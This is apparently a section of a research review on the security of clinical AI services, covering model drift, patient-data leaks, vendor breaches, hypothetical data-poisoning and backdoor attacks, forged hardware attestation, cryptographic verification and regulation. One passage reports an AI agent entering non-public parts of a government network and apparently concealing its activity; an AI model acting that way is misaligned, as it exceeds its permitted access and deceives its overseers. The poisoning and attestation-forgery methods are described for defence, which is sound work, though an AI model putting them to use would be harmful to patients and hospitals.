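A model that passes the first test can become less useful as patients or medical practice change. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a model that the Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which veterans will go into hospital or die within 90 days. They calculated scores for more than five million veterans a year and treated the top 10% as high-risk. The share of high-risk veterans who did go into hospital or die fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, so the model wrongly flagged about 18,000 more people.

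Overall accuracy and AUROC stayed about the same, so a hospital that tracked only those measures would have missed the decline. It came mostly with the COVID-19 pandemic, when veterans had fewer in-person visits and hospital stays. Kolla and colleagues link it both to changes in the model's inputs and to a fall in the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died, from 3.76% to 2.97%.

The second cause can account for almost all of it. In the first year, the model's top 10% included 48% of the veterans who went into hospital or died. If it had found the same share in the last year, the proportion of correct flags would have been

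0.48 × 2.97% / 10% ≈ 14%

The model therefore ranked veterans about as well as before, but a fixed 10% was now too many to call high-risk. Flagging fewer people might have helped more than building a new model.

The pandemic also disrupted Epic's first sepsis model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

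The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But a hospital can easily count alerts every day, without waiting for diagnoses. A sudden change in the count is a reason to repeat the full test. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, also advise retesting after any significant change to the model, data or software.

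### Failures that these tests miss

Tests of average accuracy are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose a software fault blocks the alert for one in every 100 sepsis patients. In a test with 363 cases, the model would normally catch about 225, and the fault would block about two of those alerts, well within the test's margin of error of 18 cases. Even a doctor who reviewed the two charts might see nothing unusual, because the model misses 38% of cases when it works normally.

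A larger test would eventually expose a fault that occurs at random, but not a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test data. An attacker could also wait until the silent test ended to interfere with the scores.

To find such failures, a hospital has to investigate individual cases in which the model's output makes no sense for the patient. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that incident reports record the product's version, the input, the output and what staff did next. Investigators could then recognise the same fault across patients or hospitals, even if each hospital had seen it only once.

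## Recorded incidents and the likelihood of attack

Researchers have altered scans, prompts, models and answers in experiments, but the incidents that hospitals and their suppliers have reported are mainly leaks and thefts of patient data, some of which involved no attacker.

### Patient data sent to unapproved tools

In October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore notified 3,182 patients that an employee had uploaded their data to an AI tool the hospital had not approved, according to Diaz (2026) in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*. The file was a spreadsheet about admissions and treatment between May and September. *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026) says the spreadsheet included names, record numbers, treatment dates and medications, but no Social Security numbers or financial accounts.

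The hospital discovered the upload during an internal review. It told the employee to delete the conversation and asked the company that runs the tool to delete the data. Such a hospital generally has to rely on the company's assurance that no copy remains.

Research projects have caused similar leaks. Loma Linda University Health (2026), a Californian hospital group, disclosed that someone accidentally uploaded a file of orthopaedic patients to an outside AI platform in May, during a study that its ethics board had approved. Stempniak's *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* reports that Weill Cornell Medicine in New York discovered a misuse of patient information in September.

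AI software can also leak data without anyone deciding to upload it. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 case in Ontario, where Otter's automated note-taker joined a meeting of hospital doctors through an old recurring invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

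In a more serious case in Australia in mid-2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending got into non-public parts of a government network with information on the national health programme, and appeared to conceal its activity. Bettelheim attributes this account to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

### How common unmonitored tools are

Three security companies published findings on unmonitored AI in health care in the autumn of 2026. Imprivata surveyed 250 officials responsible for security or AI strategy, and 72% said their organisations deployed AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) specifies that this happened "at least sometimes", so the figure includes both rare and routine lapses. In the same survey, 28% of organisations already used agents in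 daily operations and another 44% were testing them.

Paubox surveyed 151 health care leaders about software that staff build with AI coding assistants. As Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, 70% had found such a tool handling patient data without IT or security staff knowing. Nearly nine in ten leaders said their staff always or usually review AI-written code before it goes live. Both can be true because reviewers see only the code that somebody submits.

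More than half of these leaders said that AI-written code had contributed to hardcoded credentials, which are passwords or API keys stored in the code itself. These credentials put integrity at risk as well as confidentiality, because anyone who obtains the code can use them to pose as the hospital's software, read data and, if the credentials allow it, change data.

*Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) reports that DNSFilter also concluded that health care organisations rely on AI systems they do not monitor carefully. All three companies sell security products, so they benefit from alarming results. The two surveys also depend on what managers know and are willing to admit. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many hospitals do not know all the AI tools their staff use, but they do not measure how often anyone exploits this.

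### Break-ins at vendors and suppliers

The clearest recent compromise of an AI vendor involved Xsolis, an American company that confirmed a breach affecting 1.4 million people in June 2026. *US healthcare AI platform Xsolis confirms data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the attackers took Social Security numbers and health insurance information. Olsen and Vogel's *Tracking healthcare data breaches*, a list begun in 2023 and still updated, includes a breach of nearly the same size that appears to be the same one. They describe the company's business as case and utilization management, which includes checking whether a patient's care is medically necessary and whether the insurer should pay for it.

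The reported harm is theft of records, which requires only permission to read them. Changing an assessment requires permission to write, which an intruder with an administrator's password often has as well. In a system that helps decide what insurers pay for, false assessments could cost a hospital money or lead it to discharge a patient too early.

Two larger breaches hit suppliers that hold patient data but are not known for selling AI services. TechRadar's *More than 9.5 million patients affected by Aesto Health breach* reports that the September 2026 case affected more than two dozen of Aesto's clients. Kovacs (2026), in *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million*, reports that the attack on Oracle Health, which makes health record software, exposed the data of nearly 20 million people. Earlier filings gave far lower counts, which shows that the full extent of a known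 theft can take a long time to emerge.

*Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that outside companies were involved in 43% of health care breaches in the first half of 2026, according to US government data. The figure covers every kind of contractor that handles patient data, so it is weak evidence about AI vendors in particular.

All of these incidents are failures of confidentiality. The best-known attack on availability in health care came earlier, in February 2024, and targeted Change Healthcare, an insurance claims processor, rather than an AI service. Criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack disrupted payments and prescriptions across the United States for weeks. A hospital could lose an AI service in the same way.

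### Why altered results could go unreported

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone deliberately altering a clinical AI result. Mirsky and colleagues ran their interception test in a working hospital, but with the hospital's permission.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has done it. Let p be the chance that investigators discover an attack, recognise it as deliberate and make it public. If there have been N attacks and each has the same independent chance of coming to light, then

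chance of no public report = (1 − p)^N

If each attack has a 50% chance of being reported, five attacks have only a 3% chance of all going unreported. If that chance is 1%, 100 attacks have a 37% chance of all going unreported. Nobody has measured the chance that an attack is reported, but there are good reasons to think it is much lower for altered results than for stolen data.

Data thieves often reveal the theft by demanding a ransom or offering the data for sale, and US law requires hospitals to notify patients of a breach. But an altered result looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. Unless someone compares the hospital's records with the vendor's, an investigation could wrongly blame the model.

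Until recently, hospitals also had fewer places to report such errors. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Even when a hospital reports a wrong answer, the report rarely shows what caused it.

This reasoning does not show that attacks are happening. Zero reports are also what one would expect if there had been no attacks.

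### Eight hypothetical poisoning attacks

Researchers have no real cases to study, so they have tried to work out what an attack might look like. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 security studies and uses them to construct eight hypothetical scenarios of data poisoning. Abtahi says in a Karolinska Institutet interview, *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), that the team is not suggesting such attacks are under way.

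The table gives the team's estimates of how long each attack would go unnoticed and its confidence in each scenario.

| Effect of the attack | Attacker | Time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray model misses pneumonia in some groups of patients | Insider with PACS access | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model favours certain drugs | Insider who can rate its answers | 6–12 months | Medium |
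| Scheduling agent favours certain surgeons or sites | Insider | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model trained by several hospitals misses rare cancers | One compromised hospital | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Records of fake patients corrupt later models | Organised group | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation favours certain centres or groups | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
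| Crisis triage disadvantages certain groups | Insider with old triage data | Over 1 year | Low |
| Flawed foundation model reaches 50–200 institutions | State, competitor or vendor's employee | Over 1 year | Medium |

Abtahi and colleagues say these delays are commonly 6 to 12 months, but five of their eight scenarios would take more than a year to detect. Elsewhere they put the typical delay at 6 to 24 months. All the figures are expert judgments, and they give no scenario their highest confidence rating. The figures support the claim that detection would be slow, but not any particular number of months.

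In the X-ray scenario, an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a million training images, and the model starts to miss pneumonia in one group of patients. Hospitals already know that some groups get worse care, so anyone who noticed the pattern would probably suspect ordinary bias first. Privacy rules also make it harder to compare records across patients and hospitals, although Abtahi and colleagues accept that the law usually allows such checks if a hospital sets them up properly.

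The claim that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough to compromise a model, however large its training set, is too general. Many of the image experiments behind it used standard collections of everyday pictures, with only some medical data. In the DNA experiments by Koilakos and colleagues, more than 800 poisoned sequences were not enough for a reliable backdoor.

Abtahi and colleagues propose shortening the delay by running models from several vendors on the same cases and watching for changes in how often they disagree. Suppose two models normally disagree on 4% of scans, or about 400 in 10,000. Chance typically moves that count up or down by about 20, so a backdoor that added 20 disagreements would not stand out in the total. But if all 20 fell within a group of 500 patients, disagreements in that group would double from 20 to 40, which chance would rarely produce.

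This method works only if the hospital examines the right group, and checking many groups will produce some false alarms. The hospital would also have to pay for more than one service, and models built on the same foundation model could share the flaw. Abtahi and colleagues say the method has not been tested for this purpose.

### Who would gain from a false result

People who consider attacks likely point first to the many possible motives. Insurance fraud is perhaps the simplest, since a clinician could profit from a false finding that justifies an expensive treatment. A criminal could also extort money by proving that some results were false and demanding payment to reveal which ones. Abtahi and colleagues add sabotage by competitors, harm to a particular group of patients for ideological reasons, and product promotion, such as a drug company steering a model towards its own medicines.

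Attackers may be unlikely to tamper with clinical AI services because most of them have easier options. Geller notes that health care attracts hackers because it holds valuable data and cannot tolerate downtime. Criminals can exploit either for money without knowing any medicine. The owner of Change Healthcare told the US Senate that it had paid a $22 million ransom, and the attackers did not need to falsify any diagnoses to get it. Someone who wants to harm patients could instead disable a hospital's systems or delete its records.

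The fake-patient scenario shows how impractical the more elaborate schemes can be. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that an attacker could recruit 200 to 500 people for $20,000 to $200,000 and send them to doctors with scripted symptoms for 12 to 18 months. They consider this cheap, but hundreds of people would have to keep the secret, and the hospital would have to train a model on their records. A drug company can spend the same money on legal advertising, with a more predictable return.

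This objection is convincing for criminals who want money from strangers, but much weaker for people who need a particular decision, such as an insurer's agreement to pay for an operation or a higher place on a transplant list. Stealing data or demanding a ransom will not get them that decision. They also often supply the scan or the notes themselves, so they do not have to break into a system. Small frauds of this kind are therefore more plausible than a secret campaign against a whole hospital, and would probably attract less attention.

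### One vendor, many hospitals

A single break-in at a shared vendor could reach many hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues cite the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. Intruders inserted malicious code into its product, which the company then distributed to thousands of customers in a normal update.

Sharing a vendor does not by itself make an attack on any one hospital more likely. If 100 hospitals each run their own system, and each system has a 1% chance of being compromised per year, one hospital is compromised per year on average. If all 100 use one vendor with the same 1% risk, the average is still one per year, but all 100 hospitals are compromised at once, about once a century.

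Moving from a small hospital's systems to a large vendor's would change the risk of attack. The vendor can afford better security, but it is also a more valuable target, especially for a state that wants to cause disruption in a crisis. The higher profits from ransomware would not deter such an attacker. Past thefts and ransom demands are therefore weak evidence of how likely sabotage is, and sabotage could be very rare and still account for much of the expected harm.

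A hospital cannot reliably quantify any of these risks. It can still justify keeping copies of what it sends to an external AI service and what it receives back, because those records would also help it trace failures not caused by an attacker.

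## Technical proof of which model ran and what it returned

If a hospital's copies of its requests and results differ from the vendor's records, the copies alone do not show who made the change. Even matching copies do not show which model produced the result. Digital signatures, protected hardware and mathematical proofs can supply some of the missing evidence.

### Signing a scan

A digital signature starts with a hash of the file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one pixel of an image changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash.

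The scanner keeps a private key secret, and anyone may have the matching public key. In RSA, the method in DICOM's current signature rules, the private key is a number d and the public key is a pair of numbers, e and n:

signature = hash^d mod n

recovered hash = signature^e mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. With toy keys of n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a scan whose hash is 4 has the signature 4^7 mod 33, or 16. Anyone with the public key can check it by calculating 16^3 mod 33, which gives back 4. If an intruder adds a tumour and the altered scan has a hash of 5, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. The intruder cannot make a new signature without d, and real values of n have more than 600 digits, which makes d infeasible to work out.

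The software that checks the scan must also confirm whose public key it is using. A certificate from an organisation the hospital trusts links the key to a particular machine or person. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) leaves each site to decide how to issue and distribute certificates.

The same method can protect a vendor's result. If the server signs a liver density of 54 and someone changes it to 34 on the way back, the signature check will fail. The vendor should sign the result together with the hash of the scan, because otherwise somebody could attach a genuine "no clot" result to another patient. It should also sign a reply for every scan, including clear ones. If the vendor sends only alerts, a blocked alert leaves no signature to check.

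Signing takes almost no computing time. Most of the work is in managing the keys, because every scanner, archive and vendor needs its own, and somebody has to renew certificates and replace stolen keys.

### How far hospitals use DICOM signatures

DICOM has included digital signatures since 2001. A scanner can sign each image it creates, and a doctor or technician can sign to confirm that the pixels are the ones they approved. But DICOM does not require a scanner to sign its images, even if it supports the creator's signature.

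Few hospitals seem to use signatures. The 2020 review *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* found that very few scanners could sign images and that there was no accepted standard for managing the keys in a PACS network. Hospitals did not ask for signatures because most of their equipment could not use them, and manufacturers did not add them because hospitals did not ask. The radiologist Benoit Desjardins made the same complaint about most of DICOM's security features in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*.

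This has probably not changed much. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, proposes to modernise the rules. It notes that DICOM signatures still rely on a certificate format that most certificate authorities no longer support. The rules also still allow the hash methods MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers can construct two different files with the same hash. RSNA reports that the researchers who studied fake X-rays in 2026 recommend signing images at capture, which suggests that hospitals do not yet do so routinely.

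A hospital can find out what a product supports before buying it. DICOM's *Conformance* (2026) gives manufacturers a template for describing their products. The template includes a section on signatures, which manufacturers mark "N/A" if the product supports none.

Software can also easily invalidate a signature by making legitimate changes to an image, such as recompressing the scan or removing a patient's name that the signature covers. Under DICOM, systems that forward images are therefore supposed to remove any signature that may have become invalid and sign what they were able to verify. The vendor may then receive only the archive's signature and have to trust that the archive checked the scanner's.

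An attacker can also delete the signature from an altered scan. This works if the receiving software accepts unsigned scans, as it must while some scanners cannot sign. A small computer next to an old scanner could sign its scans, but if an intruder's device between the two alters a scan, the computer will sign the altered version.

### Attestation from protected hardware

A signed result shows who sent it, but a vendor can sign the output of any model. Attestation provides evidence about the software that produced the result. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the owner's administrators.

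Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a vendor could build such a service for a language model:

1. The vendor starts a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts.
2. The processor calculates a hash, called a measurement, of the core of the operating system and its start-up settings.
3. The measured start-up software checks the disk that holds the rest of the system.
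4. The program that runs the model checks the hash of the model's weights.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, with a key that the customer can trace to the chip's manufacturer.

The hospital's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value expected from the published code. The program inside the protected area also creates its own keys for encrypted connections, so the hospital can confirm that it is connected to that program. Large models also need a graphics processor, which issues its own signed report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the graphics processor releases its encryption keys only after these checks succeed.

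The vendor has to publish the program that runs the model but can keep the weights secret. Anyone can calculate the correct hash for an open model, but for a closed model the hospital can check only that the hash is the same as before. This would still be valuable, because a hospital that approved a model in January could confirm in June that the vendor had not changed a single weight, which repeated test cases cannot establish.

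Cai and colleagues turned to hardware because tests of a model's answers, like other statistical audits of APIs, missed subtle substitutions. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of the same models stored at lower precision, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself didn't help either, because the models gave at most a family name and a developer, and a hidden instruction could make them give a false identity. Comparing answers word for word also failed, because even with random sampling turned off, commercial services and a local copy of the same model never produced exactly the same answers across 100 questions.

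Attestation slows a model only slightly by comparison. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on one graphics processor with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced output by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request, it reduced output by 15.4% and delayed the first word by 6 milliseconds. The greater obstacle is that the vendor has to agree to provide attestation, because a hospital cannot add it from outside.

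### Weaknesses of the hardware

A hospital that relies on attestation trusts the chip's manufacturer instead of the vendor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that NVIDIA's graphics processors are proprietary and that the lack of published detail makes their protection hard for outsiders to evaluate.

Researchers have already forged attestation reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The processor encrypts this traffic, but identical data produces identical encrypted data, and the team used these repetitions to recover a secret key from a fully patched Intel machine. With that key, they could sign a report describing any software they liked. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA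 report as their own. In one test, a language model application passed every check while running with no protection.

The attacker needs physical access to the server, and the manufacturers do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel told the team that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. AMD plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Researchers who build on this hardware often exclude physical attacks from their threat models too, as *PAL*M* (2026) does for a system that attests properties of large models.

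How much this matters to a hospital depends on who owns the servers. A vendor that rents computers from a large cloud company cannot normally open them, so attestation is still strong evidence that the vendor has not substituted another model. If the vendor owns its servers, it could forge the reports, and it also has a motive to use a cheaper model. Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some services are adopting: verifying that the chip is in a secure data centre, and accepting reports only from approved chips. Both again require the hospital to trust whoever runs the data centre.

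### Zero-knowledge proofs

A vendor can return its result with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the model calculated the result correctly, without revealing the weights (*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, 2025). The proof does not depend on the secrecy of a manufacturer's key.

The vendor starts by publishing a commitment to the weights, C. Like a hash, this is a short value that fixes the weights, because the vendor cannot find other weights that match it. For a request x and an answer y, the vendor then proves this statement:

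There are weights W for which commit(W) = C and model(W, x) = y.

*NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer. A language model passes numbers through a series of layers. The vendor commits to the numbers at every layer boundary and proves each layer's computation separately. The customer checks that C belongs to the advertised model and that each layer starts with the numbers the previous one produced.

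The check would be pointless if the customer had to repeat the whole calculation. Random tests avoid this. Suppose a vendor claims that multiplying two matrices, A and B, gives M. The customer can choose a random list of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Mr

If M is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million. Real proof systems use more elaborate tests that don't require the customer to see the weights.

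Creating the proof is much harder than checking it. The table compares three systems, with the time per token calculated from published figures where necessary.

| Proof system | Model | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler (2025) | Llama-2-7B | 2,646 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | 0.39 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.015–0.024 seconds |

*DiFR* (2025) reports the compiler's time and repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate multiplies zkLLM's 803 seconds by 2,000, as if each token needed a separate proof. But one zkLLM run covers 2,048 tokens, so a vendor that waited until the answer was complete could prove all of it in about 13 minutes.

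Sable is faster still. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time per weight and token 40 to 64 times shorter than zkLLM's, though part of the gain comes from a newer graphics processor. At that rate, proving a chart and summary of 2,000 tokens would take 30 to 50 seconds. However, Sable's proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they do not guarantee that the weights stay secret. This is not a problem for an open model, but a vendor with a closed model might refuse to provide such proofs. *Sable* also describes FlashProve, a system that hides the weights and works on a much larger model, with about the same proving time for each weight the model actually uses.

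Even with these advances, proofs are slow to generate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts proving time for the published systems at 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, or 40 seconds to half an hour for the same 2,000 tokens. In the two systems with published times for running the model without a proof, proving makes it 10 to 1,000 times slower. A nurse could read the summary before the proof is ready, but the vendor would still have to pay for the computing.

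*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves work by having the vendor commit to the whole calculation and then prove only a sample of layers. The tests went up to Llama-2-70B, one of the largest models in this research, although that result comes from a single run. Sampling works well against a swap of the whole model, since nearly every layer would be wrong, but it is weaker against a small change. If a vendor altered one of the model's 80 layers and the customer checked eight at random, the customer would find the change only 10% of the time.

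*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that checks the numbers along one path through the model. Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, the customer has to assume that a different model would produce noticeably different internal numbers.

A hospital would need proofs for only a random sample of answers, chosen after it receives them. If a vendor secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model and the hospital checks 20 answers, the chance that the approved model produced all 20 is 0.9^20, or 12%. The hospital would therefore catch the vendor 88% of the time, with far fewer cases than an accuracy test would need.

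The proof would have to cover everything the vendor did to produce the answer, and most proofs do not. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing systems prove only the model's calculation. A vendor could therefore give the model an invented search result and still produce a valid proof. The version of the model that is proved can also differ from the original. zkLLM replaces some of the model's functions with approximations, whereas Sable fixes every rounding step. A hospital should therefore test the exact version that the vendor will prove, rather than assume it is as accurate as the original.

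### A linked record of every step

Hospital software selects the patient's data, converts it into the model's inputs, sends the request and displays the result. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a wrong result even when the right model ran. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* (Oke, 2026) proposes a record that connects all these steps. FHIR is a standard for exchanging health records. The design follows zero trust, the principle that no person or program gets access merely for being inside the hospital's network.

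Oke's example is a score that predicts whether a patient will need to return to hospital after discharge. The record links each score to

- the exact versions of the patient data, and the time after which the software ignored new data;
- the definitions and values of the model's inputs;
- the hash of the model, and the approval for its release;
- the permission for each step;
- what the screen showed, to whom and for which patient;
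- what the nurse or doctor did next, where the hospital records it.

The software checks these links before it acts. If the model's release lacks approval or the score belongs to a different hospital stay, the screen shows that the assessment is unavailable. The software does not substitute an old score or default to low risk, and staff plan the discharge as they normally would.

The design also includes a separate list of the events that should occur, which staff can compare with the logs to find missing records that the logs alone would not reveal. For example, if every score should have a display record and one is missing, staff know that something went wrong between the model and the screen.

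Oke has not tested the design. A small prototype, which uses only synthetic patients, handles consent and data exchange and rejects altered data packages. It does not include a model, scoring or a display for clinicians. Oke wrote the paper alone, independent experts did not review the design, and the paper reports no results from any hospital.

The paper sets out six claims and how to test them. In one proposed test, an examiner keeps a hidden record of how the system produced each score. Other people then try to reconstruct that history from the system's own evidence within a fixed time, and the examiner counts how often they get every link right. The system has to be compared with a well-run one that already tracks model versions and keeps good logs. Oke accepts that the well-run system might do just as well, in which case the extra links would add nothing.

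The record would gather sensitive information in one place, add delays and create another system that can fail. It also shares a weakness with DICOM signatures, because converting a record between versions of FHIR changes the file and can invalidate its signature. Oke proposes keeping the original and signing the converted copy separately. Staff may also trust a wrong score more because it comes with impressive evidence, so another proposed test would measure how often clinicians follow bad advice.

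### A correct signature on a wrong answer

All four methods can succeed while the patient gets a wrong result. For example, a vendor might unknowingly build its service on the BRCA1 classifier that Koilakos and colleagues poisoned by reversing the training labels for one part of the gene. If a laboratory then signs and sends a harmful variant from that part, the service could classify it as harmless.

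The vendor calculated the approved hash from the poisoned weights, so every check passes. The processor reports that the approved program loaded the approved weights, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms that these weights give the harmful variant a score of 0.35. The vendor signs the score, and the linked record ties it to the right patient, model and release. The checks confirm that the poisoned model ran as approved, but its score does not make the variant stand out. Oke notes that an intact evidence chain can fully document an unsafe decision.

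Proof about the training data would not necessarily reveal the false labels. *ZKPROV* (2025) shows, in under a second, that a medical language model was trained on an authorised dataset. If the dataset already contained the false labels when it was authorised, the proof would still pass.

The evidence becomes useful once somebody discovers the fault. A laboratory that tests the parts of the gene separately could publish the faulty model's hash, and every other laboratory could search its records for that hash to find the patients to reassess. Without proof of which model ran, a vendor's customers could not be sure whether they had used the faulty one.

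Signatures have the same limit at the input. *Solutions to Deepfakes* (2024) describes photographing a fake picture with a camera app that signs its images. The signature was valid because the app had taken that photograph. A clinician could do the same with a picture of somebody else's skin lesion. *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation* proposes moving the signing into the sensor, which leaves less opportunity to alter the data before it is signed. But a sensor records whatever reaches it, so it would also sign a photograph of a fake picture.

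## What regulators require vendors to disclose and secure

A hospital cannot add signatures, logs or attestation to a vendor's service, so it depends on what the law or a contract requires of the vendor. The United States and the European Union (EU) both regulate diagnostic software as a medical device. In 2026 the EU postponed its AI-specific rules for such devices by a year, and the US repealed a rule that required developers of health record software to describe their predictive tools.

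### Which software the rules cover

In the US, the strictest duties apply only to medical devices. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
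3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to that professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads scans fails the first condition and is therefore a device. The fourth condition is difficult for a black-box service to meet, because a doctor cannot review reasons that the software does not show. Even when software does show its reasons, they can be plausible but wrong, as in the surgical video experiments.

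FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency applies the four conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the previous version (2022) thought it imposed limits that Congress had not written into the law. The new version is more lenient. For example, FDA will not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA issued the new guidance without asking for public comment and that the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

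In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software with a medical purpose, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers software that interprets tests on samples, such as DNA tests. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from an independent testing organisation before it can be sold. The AI Act of 2024 adds further duties and classes AI in a medical device as "high-risk" if the device needs that approval.

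The MDR and IVDR already apply, but the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL shows that the compliance date for AI in medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that stand-alone high-risk systems, including software that triages emergency patients, must comply from 2 December 2027.

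Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems on the market before the deadline. The duties apply to such a system only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that starts selling a product in July 2028 could therefore sell the same design for years without meeting the duties, and would have a reason not to improve it.

The duties may never apply directly to medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move the MDR and IVDR to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to products in that part. The Omnibus has already moved machinery there, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

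RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, opposes the move in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), though its members earn money from testing. The proposal had not become law by early December 2026.

### Protection against manipulation

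Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must give FDA a software bill of materials and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. It must also release patches and run processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of security.

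A software bill of materials lists a product's components, including commercial and open-source ones, with details such as supplier and version. If researchers find a flaw in a library that reads DICOM files, the maker can search its lists to find every product that contains the library. RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices* notes that the list shows where components came from. The law requires makers to send the list to FDA but not to hospitals, though FDA's guidance recommends that hospitals get it too.

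Such a list would help little against a poisoned model, because a backdoored copy of an open model from a public repository can have the same name and version number as the original. The list would expose the copy only if it included a hash of the weights and someone compared it with the original's hash.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in February, recommends how makers should meet their duties under section 524B, for example by authenticating users and checking that nobody has altered code or data. Those duties are binding, but the recommendations are not, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out. A separate FDA draft from January 2025 lists data poisoning and inputs crafted to cause model errors among the threats that makers of AI devices should consider.

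The FDA can keep a device off the market if its maker does not meet the security duties. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) describes a second risk for makers: the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of a false claim. In July 2025, the DNA sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold US agencies machines with insecure software. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true.

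Software that is not a medical device still falls under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the US law on patient data, if it handles identifiable records for a hospital. The rule requires hospitals and their contractors to protect electronic records from improper alteration. This covers an intruder who changes a note on a server, but it does not require the model to resist a misleading sentence that an authorised user typed into the chart.

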